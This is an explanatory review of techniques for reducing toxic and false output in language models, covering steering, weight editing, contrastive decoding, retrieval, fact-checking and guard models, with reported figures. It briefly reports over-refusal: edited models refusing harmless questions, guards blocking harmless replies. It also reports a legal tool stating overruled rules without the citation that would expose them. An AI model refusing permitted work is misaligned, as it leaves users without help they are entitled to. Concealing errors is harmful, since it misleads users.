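Asking a model to behave differently is simpler than altering its activations, and often works better. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each target behavior was defined at three levels of detail, from broadest to narrowest, such as an enthusiastic tone, a celebratory style and the word "hooray". A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 4 on how well it matched the target, how well it followed the user's instruction and how fluent it was, and the researchers combined the three scores.

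On Gemma 2 9B, a plain prompt scored 3.10 on average, a vector computed from averages scored 1.98, and a vector optimised by training scored 2.56. Nearly all of the gap between the prompt and the vectors came from narrow targets. On broad targets, the average-based vector scored 2.76 and the trained vector 2.94, close to the prompt's score of about 3. On the narrowest targets, the vectors scored 0.07 and 1.72, while the prompt did as well as it had on broad ones.

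Xu and colleagues tested personality, sentiment and style, not toxicity. Avoiding abuse is a broad target, so steering may compete better there than it did on average in their tests. The direct evidence is mixed. In Li, Chen and colleagues' 4chan experiment, strong steering beat a prompt on the model trained on clean text, but weak steering did so on only one of the two tests. Goyal and colleagues found that strong steering beat prompting, fine-tuning and DPO, but made GPT-2 less fluent.

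Some researchers now try to copy what makes prompts effective. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) acknowledge in *Steer Like the LLM* that steering still struggles to outperform prompting. They studied how a prompt changes the activations and built a steering method that similarly varies its strength from token to token. It compared well with other strong steering methods, particularly when only highly coherent text was counted. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) builds on another difference between prompting and steering, which is that a prompt enters only at the beginning yet continues to guide the text that follows. The paper proposes a form of steering that borrows this feature to preserve more of the model's abilities.

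A prompt also works on any model, whereas steering requires reading and changing the model's activations. A company that rents a closed model over the internet can't steer it this way unless the developer allows it.

### Editing the weights

Steering has to run every time the model generates text, unless the developer builds a constant shift into the weights. Knowledge editing changes selected weights from the outset. Researchers developed it to correct single facts, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing*, adapted it to harmful replies. Their method, DINM, needs one harmful prompt with a safe and an unsafe reply:

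1. Run both replies through the model and find the layer where their activations are furthest apart.
2. Unfreeze one block of weights in that layer and freeze all the others.
3. Adjust those weights over a few steps to make the safe reply more likely, with a penalty for changing the model's answer to an unrelated question.

With this method, every prompt also includes a sentence instructing the model to answer reasonable requests correctly. The researchers tested the method on harmful questions combined with tricks for getting past a model's defences. The table compares the method with training on many examples and includes accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions.

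| Method | Llama 2 7B Chat: safe replies | Llama 2 7B Chat: TriviaQA | Mistral 7B: safe replies | Mistral 7B: TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.9% | 55.2% | 48.0% | 51.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 81.3% | 54.6% | 87.5% | 10.3% |
| DPO | 84.2% | 50.1% | 93.7% | 6.1% |
| DINM | 92.2% | 51.6% | 97.1% | 42.9% |

DINM gave the most safe replies on both models and damaged Mistral's knowledge far less than the other two methods did. In a related test on Mistral, the extra sentence alone produced 72% safe replies, compared with 97% when the researchers also edited the weights. Editing a randomly chosen layer instead gave 68%, so the improvement depended on editing the right layer.

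The edited models sometimes refused harmless questions, such as which city is the seat of the International Criminal Court, and tended to repeat themselves. The nine kinds of harm in the test went well beyond abusive language, so the results are better evidence of how well the models refuse bad requests than of how politely they write.

Edits may not last, because developers often fine-tune a model again for a new purpose. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) compared 254 combinations of model, editing method, number of edits and later training. In Llama 2, 1,000 edits made with a method called AlphaEdit had a success rate of 93%. Fine-tuning on unrelated commonsense questions reduced that rate to 50% when only a small set of added weights was trained, and to 24% when all the weights were. Other combinations kept far more of their edits, including GPT-J,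 which kept nearly all of its 1,000 edits from another method after full fine-tuning.

*Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) suggests a reason edits are fragile. A model learns a fact in pretraining from many differently worded passages and probably stores it across several layers, while an edit often relies on a single wording and is concentrated in the layer it changed. Both experiments concerned facts rather than abuse, but DINM also changes one layer using one example, so its edits could have the same weakness. Developers who rely on such edits should repeat the safety tests after any further fine-tuning. Cheng and colleagues expect many models will need editing again.

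## The case for steering word choice during generation

A developer can also leave the trained model unchanged and correct its choice of each token as it generates text. A single model can then serve many policies. A company could apply a strong correction in a children's game and none in a tool for crime novelists, and change either policy without retraining. Shao and colleagues used a correction of this kind to rewrite training text, but it can also run while the model answers users.

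### Correcting a large model with two small ones

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 on about 160,000 online comments that at least half of the annotators had called toxic. They fine-tuned another on 1.4 million comments that no annotator had called toxic. People labelled the comments, but nobody rated the language model's own answers, so this isn't RLHF. At every token, the program runs both guides alongside the base model and combines their logits:

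new logit = base logit + α × (non-toxic guide's logit − toxic guide's logit)

One of the paper's examples is the prompt "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed", which is likely to continue violently if the next word is "her". The table uses invented logits for three possible next words, with α set to 2.

| Next word | Base logit | Non-toxic guide | Toxic guide | Correction | New logit | Probability |
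|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| her | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 × (1 − 2) = −2 | 1 | 67% → 9% |
| his | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 2 × (1.5 − 1) = +1 | 3 | 24% → 67% |
| the | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 2 × (1.5 − 1) = +1 | 2 | 9% → 24% |

Before the correction, the exponentials of the logits are 20.1, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 30.2, so "her" has a probability of 20.1 ÷ 30.2, or 67%. After the correction, the exponential for "her" is 2.7 and its probability is 9%.

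Subtracting one guide from the other cancels what they share, such as the style of online comments, and leaves mostly what separates toxic comments from the rest. On 10,000 harmless prompts, the non-toxic guide alone had a toxicity probability of 46%, only slightly below the 52% for the original GPT-2 Large, compared with 13% for the full method. The program also applies nucleus sampling to the base model's probabilities before correcting them, so the guides can't introduce a word that was improbable under the base model.

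The correction raised perplexity from 25.5 to 32.4, which indicates somewhat less fluent text, but human judges found the corrected text as fluent as GPT-2's and less toxic. The best evidence for the idea of many policies is that a guide needs little data. With about 650 toxic comments and three minutes of fine-tuning, the method reduced toxicity about as much as the strongest earlier technique.

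### The 2026 replication

In *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026) repeated the experiment with the original guides and GPT-2 Small as the base model. They lowered α to 1.5 and added a repetition penalty, because the corrected text had been repetitive. They also tried prompts from ToxiGen, whose hateful statements avoid slurs. The model wrote one continuation per prompt, and Perspective API scored it.

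| Test | Continuations scored as toxic | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| RealToxicityPrompts, no correction | 4.2% | 0.2 seconds |
| RealToxicityPrompts, DExperts | 0% | 2.0 seconds |
| ToxiGen, DExperts | 1.5% | 3.2 seconds |

The perfect score on RealToxicityPrompts is more consistent with the original result than it seems. Liu and colleagues sampled 25 continuations per prompt and reported a toxicity probability of 13%, which is the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation. If the continuations were independent, only about one in 200 was toxic, so a test with one continuation per prompt could easily find none.

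The toxic continuations on ToxiGen included stereotypes presented as statistics and compliments that contained an insult. Surana and colleagues think the toxic guide missed these because it was trained mostly on openly abusive comments, and they suggest training it on implicit hate as well. That seems sensible, but their test can't show how much weaker the method is on such text. They never ran GPT-2 on ToxiGen without the correction, and they allowed 30 tokens per continuation instead of 20, which gave the model more chances to produce something toxic. Perspective API may also miss implicit hate, so the true share of toxic continuations could be above 1.5%.

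They attribute the longer delay on ToxiGen to the method needing more computation for difficult prompts. A simpler explanation is the number of tokens. DExperts does the same calculation for each one, so 50% more tokens would account for most of the 60% increase in time. The tenfold slowdown on ordinary prompts probably also reflects their setup. Liu and colleagues measured a slowdown of 2 to 3.5 times, depending on the size of the guides, which is closer to what would be expected from running three models instead of one.

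### Adjusting the prompt instead of the probabilities

Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, do without guides and leave the token probabilities alone. Their method, TIDE, changes the prompt's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its tokens when they enter the model. It needs an automatic toxicity scorer and proceeds by trial and error:

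1. Generate a continuation and score its toxicity.
2. Make 8 or 16 copies of the embeddings, add a small random change to each, and generate and score a continuation from every copy.
3. Estimate which direction increases toxicity, and move the embeddings a fixed distance the opposite way.
4. Repeat until the score falls below 0.5, up to ten times, without letting the embeddings drift too far from the originals.

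The estimate in the third step is:

direction = average of [ (new toxicity − old toxicity) ÷ μ × random change ]

Here μ sets the size of the random changes. Suppose the first continuation has a toxicity score of 0.7, and one random change raises the score to 0.8 while another lowers it to 0.4. The embeddings then move away from the first change and, three times as strongly, towards the second. The adjustments were so small that converting the embeddings back into tokens always returned the original prompt.

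The researchers generated three continuations for each of 1,199 difficult prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. In the table, a prompt counts as toxic if at least one of its continuations scored above 0.5.

| Model | Toxic prompts | Perplexity | Average time with TIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 63.9% → 0.3% | 4.1 → 5.5 | 4.4 seconds |
| Qwen3 4B | 29.5% → 0.3% | 4.3 → 4.2 | 2.9 seconds |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.7% → 6.0% | 3.5 → 5.2 | 9.0 seconds |

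Qwen3 came out in 2025, so the method works on at least one fairly recent model. But the rates are low partly because TIDE keeps searching until Perspective API gives a score below 0.5, and the test uses the same scorer and threshold. When Saglam and Kalogerias rescored the Llama continuations with Detoxify, TIDE's average maximum toxicity was 0.123. RAD, a faster method that adjusts token probabilities with a trained reward model, scored 0.127 at a similar perplexity and took about one second per prompt. On Qwen3, TIDE was still clearly better, at 0.091 against 0.237. The study compared TIDE with six other methods, but not with the simplest one, generating many continuations and keeping the least toxic.

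DExperts did badly in the same test, lowering the share of prompts that led GPT-2 to produce toxic text only from 63.9% to 56.2%. The prompts were harder than those Liu and colleagues had used, and the temperature, a number that divides the logits before they become probabilities, was much lower. At the test's setting of 0.1, the model almost always picks the most likely token. Saglam and Kalogerias attribute another method's failure to this low temperature, because a small correction rarely changes which token is most likely. The same may be true of DExperts. At a temperature of 1, TIDE reduced the share of prompts that led to toxic text to zero on both GPT-2 and Qwen3, but it had to generate 72 continuations in each round of its search.

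### Comparing a model's layers

A program can make a similar subtraction inside a single model, with an early layer in place of the toxic guide. Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, used this to improve factual accuracy. Normally only the last layer's activations become logits, but the same final step also works on the activations of earlier layers. In their example about the capital of Washington State, "Seattle" is likely at every layer, while the correct answer, "Olympia", becomes likely only in the later ones. DoLa favours tokens whose probability has risen:

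score = log(probability at the last layer) − log(probability at an early layer)

For each new token, DoLa compares the last layer's probabilities with those of the early layer that differs most from it. Suppose "Seattle" falls from 50% at the early layer to 45% at the last, while "Olympia" rises from 5% to 35%. An ordinary model would still give "Seattle" the higher probability. DoLa uses the ratios of late to early probability, which are 0.9 for "Seattle" and 7 for "Olympia". If these are the only two candidates, it gives "Seattle" 11% and "Olympia" 89%.

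The program first discards any token less than a tenth as likely as the top one. Without this filter, a nonsense token whose probability rose from one in a billion to one in a million would have a ratio of 1,000 and would be chosen.

DoLa raised the combined score for truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA by 12 to 17 percentage points across four sizes of LLaMA, and added at most 8% to the running time. But some of the gain came from answering more often. With DoLa, LLaMA-33B's share of "I have no comment" replies fell from 38% to 8%, and its share of truthful answers fell from 62.5% to 56.4%. For example, it originally declined to comment on the effects of red shoes, but with DoLa it answered that they make it harder to hide, which the grader marked as false. In the other three models, the share of truthful answers rose by 4 to 12 points.

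Later results are mixed. In *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models*, Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai (2026) retested DoLa on FACTOR, where a model picks the true continuation of a passage from four options. On the Wikipedia passages, accuracy rose from 60.6% to 64.6% for Mistral 7B but fell from 72.1% to 70.4% for LLaMA-65B, which had improved slightly in the original experiment. DoLa added a delay of 24%. These results are a reason to test DoLa separately on each model. Sakai and colleagues used only multiple-choice tests and no model newer than Llama 3.2, from 2024, so their results don't show whether DoLa helps models from 2025 and 2026 write fewer false statements.

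Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DSCD*, adapted the idea to harmful replies. DSCD, short for Detoxification with Self-Constrained Decoding, combines the probabilities from four layers:

- The toxic layer is the one where the activations for a safe and an unsafe reply differ most, as in DINM, the weight-editing method.
- The safety layer is the one whose probabilities differ most from the toxic layer's.
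- The hallucination layer is the one whose probabilities differ most from the last layer's.
- The last layer supplies the model's ordinary probabilities.

unwanted = hallucination layer − safety layer + toxic layer

score = log(last layer ÷ unwanted)

The layers' names are stronger than their definitions justify. The safety layer's predictions only have to differ from the toxic layer's; they don't have to favour safe words. In Llama 2 and Mistral, the safety layer was usually an early layer, whose predictions are far from finished.

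DSCD made replies safer on SafeEdit, the set of harmful questions on which Wang and colleagues tested DINM. The average share of safe replies rose from 57.5% to 65.9% for Llama 2 7B Chat, from 43.3% to 51.3% for Mistral 7B and from 42.1% to 57.9% for Qwen2 7B. This version of DSCD needs a safe and an unsafe reply to every prompt to find the toxic layer, which makes it impractical for live use. A quicker version, which uses the same toxic layer for every prompt, reached 62.1% on Llama 2 and 48.1% on Mistral. It took 5% longer than ordinary generation on Mistral and 16% longer on Qwen2.

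DINM alone reached 95.2% on Llama 2, and adding DSCD raised this to 98.8%. DSCD therefore looks more useful as a supplement to weight editing than as a replacement. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that they used Llama 2 rather than the newer Llama 3.

### Comparing answers with and without a document

Context-aware decoding, which Shi and colleagues introduced in 2023, addresses claims that a supplied document doesn't support. As Chuang and colleagues describe it, the aim is to make a model pay more attention to its context when it summarises a text or when the text conflicts with what it learned in training. The program runs the model twice for each token, once with the document and once without:

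new logit = (1 + α) × logit with the document − α × logit without it

Suppose a notice lists an office's closing time as six, but the model learned in training that it closes at five. With the notice, the logits are 2 for "six" and 2.5 for "five", so "six" has a probability of only 38%. Without the notice, they are 0 and 3. If α is 1, the new logits are 2 × 2 − 0 = 4 for "six" and 2 × 2.5 − 3 = 2 for "five", and the probability of "six" rises to 88%. If the notice is out of date, the method makes the wrong answer more likely. It therefore depends on the accuracy of the documents, which usually come from retrieval.

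In models that describe images, contrastive decoding compares the real input with a corrupted version, such as a blurred picture. This is meant to lower the scores of objects that aren't in the picture without lowering the rest. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested three such methods in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* and found that the contrast raised the scores of invented objects as often as it lowered them. When the researchers replaced the contrast with random noise of similar size, the results stayed the same or improved.

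Bendre and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in captions to the filter that discards unlikely tokens, which DoLa and DSCD also use. The filter makes the model choose its top token more often, and making it do so without any contrast gave most of the same benefit. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) had already reached a similar conclusion about yes-or-no questions, where the contrast mainly pushed answers towards "yes", which helped models that answered "no" too often.

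These findings don't transfer directly to text. For example, DoLa's multiple-choice gains can't come from less random sampling, because the model only scores the answers it is given. But the noise test takes little compute, and developers should run it on a text model before attributing any improvement to the contrast.

### Who can use these methods

DExperts and context-aware decoding need the model's logits before it draws each token. Many commercial services return only finished text or the probabilities of a few top tokens, but partial access can be enough. In 2021 OpenAI's service gave the probabilities of the top 100 tokens, and Liu and colleagues used these to cut the toxicity probability of a small version of GPT-3 from 51.5% to 11.1%. The guide models also have to divide text into the same tokens as the base model, or the program can't match their logits with the base model's.

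DoLa and DSCD also require the activations of earlier layers. TIDE needs no logits, but it has to submit embeddings, which a text-only service doesn't accept. The company that runs a closed model can use any of these methods, but its customers mostly can't.

### Why a false name is harder to catch than an insult

A slur is abusive in almost any sentence, so a guide trained on toxic comments can learn to give it a high logit whatever the subject. A guide trained on false statements would need factual knowledge, as would a data filter or an AI judge, because the same answer can be true or false depending on the question. Queen Urraca was the wrong answer to a question about Afonso II's mother but would have been correct if the question had been about his wife.

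Steering is harder because a name often takes several tokens, and the first may be a fragment that many names share. By the time the program can identify the name, the model has already generated part of it, and the remaining tokens are almost certain. Implicit hate poses a similar problem because each word in a stereotype may be harmless even when the whole sentence is objectionable.

Comparing layers helps only when the right answer is already gaining probability inside the model, as "Olympia" was. Chuang and colleagues acknowledge that DoLa can't correct misinformation the model learned in training. If the model never learned who Afonso's mother was, the later layers may favour a more plausible wrong name, and DoLa would then make that name more likely.

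## The case for retrieval, fact-checking and filters outside the model

When a model never learned a fact, a program can look it up and give the model a page that contains it. People who favour this approach think developers should supply documents to answer from, check the draft against sources and screen the text for abuse, rather than rely on the model's memory for facts and its training to prevent abusive output. These methods can work with a closed model rented over the internet, and correcting an outdated fact means replacing a document instead of retraining the model.

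### How retrieval works

Retrieval-augmented generation has five steps:

1. Index: a program splits a collection of documents into passages and turns each one into an embedding, here a single list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. Search: the program turns the user's question into an embedding as well and finds the passages with the most similar ones.
3. Insert: it puts those passages into the prompt, next to the question.
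4. Answer: the language model writes a reply from the prompt.
5. Cite: the reply names the passage behind each claim, so that the user can check it.

A common measure of similarity between a question q and a passage d is:

similarity = (q · d) ÷ (length of q × length of d)

If embeddings had only two numbers, a question at (3, 4) would have a similarity of 24 ÷ 25 = 0.96 to a passage at (4, 3) and 15 ÷ 25 = 0.6 to one at (5, 0), so the program would pick the first passage.

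Each step can fail. The collection may not contain the answer, and even if it does, the search may return the wrong document. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) report in *Hallucination-Free?* that Lexis+ AI, a legal research tool, offered *Luther v. Locke* when asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten. The judge is fictional, and the case is a real one decided by a different judge. The tool probably returned it because the plaintiff was called Luther and the short court order used the word "judge" nine times.

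The model can also misread the right document. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against sleeping on state land as being in force, and cited the case in which the state's Supreme Court had struck it down. Magesh and colleagues add that a model may apply a general rule that was common in its training data instead of an exception in the text it was given.

Finally, a real source may not support the sentence that cites it. In an example from *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote that the SimpleQA test covers time-sensitive knowledge and cited the paper that introduced the test. But that paper limits the test to questions whose answers don't change over time.

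### When the documents don't settle the question

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, studied what models do when the retrieved text is inadequate. They call the text sufficient if it contains enough information to support a plausible answer. For the question "What country does Ali live in?", the sentence "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. The answer doesn't have to be true, so a program can apply this test without knowing the right answer. However, a document containing a mistake can also pass.

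Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the definition and one worked example, labelled 93% of 115 difficult cases correctly. The researchers then used it to sort questions from three public sets. In Musique, whose questions require combining several facts, 55.4% of questions came with insufficient text.

Supplying documents made all three of the larger models less willing to abstain:

| Model | Abstained without documents | Abstained with documents |
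|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |

Some of this drop is an intended effect of retrieval, since the documents helped the models answer more questions correctly. But the models also gave many wrong answers to questions the documents didn't settle. Joren and colleagues suggest that having any text to work from may make a model more confident.

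Better search wouldn't remove all of these errors. Even with sufficient text, the models usually answered wrongly more often than they abstained. Sometimes the model had every fact it needed but combined them wrongly. In other cases the model wasn't at fault, because the document contradicted the benchmark's answer.

Making the system abstain whenever the text is insufficient would throw away a lot of good answers, because the best models got 35% to 62% of such questions right. They often knew the missing piece from training, and on a yes-or-no question a guess has an even chance. Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency label with the model's own estimate of how likely its answer is to be right:

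estimated chance of an error = σ( a + b × confidence + c × sufficiency )

Sufficiency is either 1 or 0, and σ again maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The program fits a, b and c to earlier answers. The system abstains when the estimate is above a limit that the developer sets. The method works with closed models because it does not use or change their weights.

Knowing whether the text was sufficient helped most with Gemma 27B on HotPotQA, another set of questions that combine facts. When the system answered only the questions it was surest about, its accuracy was more than 10% higher than with confidence alone. On Musique, where Gemma got only 18.4% right, the fitted value of c was zero, so knowing whether the text was sufficient added nothing. The researchers also fine-tuned models on examples with "I don't know" as the answer, but the models still answered wrongly more often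 than they abstained.

### A test of commercial legal tools

Some companies have marketed retrieval as a cure for hallucination. After courts penalised lawyers for citing cases that ChatGPT made up, LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" for Lexis+ AI. Magesh and colleagues tested that product, two from its main competitor, Thomson Reuters, and GPT-4 without retrieval.

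The researchers prepared 202 questions and registered them in advance so nobody could suspect them of picking ones the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation. Another 70 concerned law that had changed or that differs from place to place, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers graded every answer by hand. Another grader independently marked 48 of the answers and agreed with the original grades 85.4% of the time.

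An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it. Refusals and correct answers without citations counted as incomplete.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | just over 1 in 6 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 1 in 3 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | just over 1 in 6 |

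Ask Practical Law AI's overall hallucination rate was as low as Lexis+ AI's only because it gave so many incomplete answers. It searches articles written by Thomson Reuters' own lawyers instead of cases and statutes. Excluding incomplete answers, about a fifth of Lexis+ AI's answers contained hallucinations, compared with more than 40% for each of the other two tools. Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, so each contained more claims that could be wrong.

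All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4. But when the two Thomson Reuters products did answer, their answers weren't significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. The comparison may also overstate the benefit of retrieval, because the researchers had instructed GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which probably caused some wrong answers.

LexisNexis could defend its advertisement in a narrow sense, since the citations did link to real documents. When the tools made errors, they mostly misstated real cases. Westlaw's tool reversed the Supreme Court's holding in *Robers v. United States*, and in another answer it presented a company's announcement as the court's ruling. Searching for a case by name easily exposes an invented one, but these mistakes can only be found by reading the case.

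The researchers ran the tests in the spring of 2024, and LexisNexis released a second version of its tool soon afterwards, so the exact rates are weak evidence about the products on sale now. But misread sources were still the main problem in a much more recent test.

### Hallucination with web search

*HalluHard*, published in February 2026, contains 950 questions on legal cases, academic research, medical guidelines and programming. A second model plays the user and generates two follow-up questions in each conversation. The model under test must cite a source for its factual claims, and an automatic checker looks up the sources. A claim counts as hallucinated if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support it. For programming, the checker judges each reply as a whole and counts it as hallucinated if its code installs, imports or calls something that doesn't exist.

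Fan and colleagues tested two models with and without web search. The table shows the models' hallucination rates, meaning the share of claims (or, for programming, replies) that the checker marked as hallucinated.

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5: without → with search | GPT-5.2 Thinking: without → with search |
|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% → 33.0% | 33.5% → 35.6% |
| Research questions | 84.0% → 29.6% | 75.3% → 52.6% |
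| Medical guidelines | 85.6% → 29.2% | 74.0% → 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% → 29.0% | 32.2% → 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% → 30.2% | 53.8% → 38.2% |

The best result was about 30%. Search helped greatly with research and medicine, but made Opus slightly worse at programming and GPT-5.2 slightly worse at law.

On the research questions, search greatly reduced citations to sources that don't exist or have the wrong details, from 38.6% to 7.0% of Opus's claims and from 28.1% to 6.4% of GPT-5.2's. Claims that the source didn't support fell by a smaller proportion, from 83.9% to 29.5% for Opus and from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2. One reason is that many papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models couldn't open from their search results, so they had to write about papers without reading them. Opus cited more encyclopedia pages and GPT-5.2 more research papers, so part of Opus's lead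 may come from choosing sources that are easier to read.

Opus's 30% rate comes from deliberately hard questions and counts a true statement with the wrong source as a hallucination, so it doesn't measure how much of what Opus tells ordinary users is false. On simpler questions, search nearly solves the problem. Fan and colleagues report that GPT-5 with reasoning and web search got 95.1% of SimpleQA right. In OpenAI's 2025 tests on FActScore, which splits long answers into separate claims, 3.7% of the same model's claims were wrong without browsing and 1.0% with it.

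The weakest step also depends on the task. In *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs*, Mirac Suzgun and colleagues asked six models with search tools about the news, and the models had the most trouble finding the relevant reports. On the research questions in *HalluHard*, models usually found a real source and then got its contents wrong.

Newer models will probably do better on *HalluHard*, because later and larger models in the same family usually did. GPT-5 without search or extended reasoning scored 71.8%, and GPT-5.2 scored 58.8% (lower is better). Extra reasoning helped less reliably. It improved GPT-5.2's score but barely changed Opus's on legal cases, which was 46.2% at low effort and 44.8% at high. More effort also produced longer answers, which gave the models more chances to be wrong.

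### Checking the answer after drafting

A system can also check a draft before the user sees it. In 2023, researchers at Meta proposed chain-of-verification, which uses only the model itself. The model writes a draft, lists questions to test the draft's claims, answers each question separately, and then revises the draft where the answers conflict with it.

In the strictest version, the model can't see the draft while it answers the questions, because otherwise it tends to repeat its errors. *HalluHard* found that between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a model's first reply turned up again later in the conversation.

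A check of this kind can catch a slip in a long answer if the model gets the same fact right when asked about it alone. It can't catch an error that the model makes every time. If the model believes that Urraca was the mother of Afonso II, it will name her in the draft and again in the check, and the error will pass. The same goes for the check that Kalai and colleagues used, in which a model answers twice and abstains if the answers differ. (Whether a model's own uncertainty can expose such errors is a question for the next section.)

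A search engine gives the checker information that the model may not have. The usual program for scoring long answers, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE), works in four steps:

1. A model splits the answer into claims that make sense on their own.
2. For each claim, it writes a search query and reads the short extracts that Google returns.
3. It does this five times, taking the earlier results into account.
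4. It decides whether the results support the claim.

Short extracts are enough to check a birthplace but not a detail in a long document's footnotes, so SAFE can reject a true claim because the extracts left out the evidence. It can also accept a false claim because an extract was ambiguous.

Fan and colleagues therefore built a checker that opens the full pages, including PDF files. It searches until it has enough evidence or has completed five rounds, then judges separately whether the source exists and whether it supports the claim. To test it, two postgraduates spent about ten hours checking over 120 claims from ten answers about research papers. They agreed 92.5% of the time on whether the source supported the claim. The new checker agreed with their joint verdict 87.9% of the time, compared with 84.9% for an OpenAI model with web search and 81.8% for SAFE. The ranking is tentative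 because the test covered only ten answers.

An agreement of 88% is good enough for comparing models but less useful for correcting a single answer. Take a biography with 18 true claims and two false ones, and assume that the checker is wrong about 12% of claims of either kind. On average it would flag 1.8 of the false claims and 2.2 of the true ones, so deleting every flagged claim would remove more true claims than false ones. The flags would still help a person decide which claims to check.

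A badly designed check can even hide errors. Magesh and colleagues noticed that Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspect that the tool adds citations after writing the text and leaves out any case marked as overruled. The user then gets the bad rule without the citation that would have exposed it. In one answer, the rule came from a Missouri decision that the state's Supreme Court had rejected, and that decision appeared only in the search results below the answer.

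### Guard models for abusive text

A guard model is a separate classifier that reads the user's prompt, the model's reply or both, and blocks whatever breaks a policy. Some guards also read images. Many guards score each text from 0 to 1, and the developer chooses the threshold above which the system blocks it.

The table uses invented figures for 1,000 replies, of which 20 are abusive.

| Threshold | Abusive replies blocked | Abusive replies missed | Harmless replies blocked |
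|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 4 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 19 | 1 | 49 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 stops three more abusive replies at the price of 39 more harmless ones. (Blocking harmless text is a close relative of over-refusal, a cost that a later section weighs.)

*OpenGuardrails* (2025) lets the developer specify with each request the threshold and the kinds of content to look for. A bank could look for leaked data and fraudulent advice, and a creative-writing site could switch off the filter for political content, without retraining the guard.

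Researchers commonly summarise a guard's accuracy in a single number, the F1 score. Precision is the share of blocked texts that really broke the policy, and recall is the share of policy-breaking texts that the guard blocked:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

In the invented example, F1 is 0.65 at the highest threshold, 0.70 at the middle one and 0.43 at the lowest. The middle threshold scores highest only because F1 gives equal weight to a missed insult and a blocked harmless reply.

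### Guards that read the developer's own policy

Older guard models learn a fixed list of harms in training. Llama Guard 4, for example, was built around its own categories, though developers can replace the category names and definitions in the prompt. Newer guards are meant to apply whatever policy they are given. A judge model applies a constitution in much the same way, but it does so to produce training data, while a guard checks text when the system is in use.

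*LPG* (2026) describes a guard that receives the text and a numbered list of rules. It first infers the user's intent, then compares it with the rules and returns either "safe", or "unsafe" with the numbers of the broken rules. Requiring the guard to name a rule makes it harder to block text on a vague suspicion and lets the developer check the decision against that rule.

Another design checks for one kind of harm at a time. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) uses a guard called Shieldstral to apply the moderation policy of Bluesky, a social network. The program gives the guard the policy and the post and asks ten separate questions, one for each type of harm. It then applies the label with the highest score, or no label if every score is below 0.5. This takes ten runs of the guard for each post, which is a lot of computation for a busy network.

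In *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025), guard models trained to follow user-written policies detected standard harms more accurately than fixed guard models. On other kinds of policies, they were competitive with leading reasoning models and took a fraction of the time.

*Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) gives more detailed figures for a compact guard model released in August 2026. The model can answer immediately or reason first. The table compares its F1 scores on two sets of custom policies with those of an older guard, Granite Guardian 3.3.

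| Policy | Nemotron, answering at once | Nemotron, reasoning first | Granite Guardian 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set: safety | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| First set: finance | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| First set: tax | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| First set: injected instructions | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Second set: game | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Second set: public prosecutor | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Second set: book publisher | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
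| Second set: language learning | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Second set: film | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.81 |

Accuracy varied more between policies than between guards. Having the guards reason before answering raised five of the scores and lowered three, including the one for safety, so a developer would have to test it on their own policy. None of these policies covers abusive language alone, so the scores are only a rough guide to how well the guards catch it.

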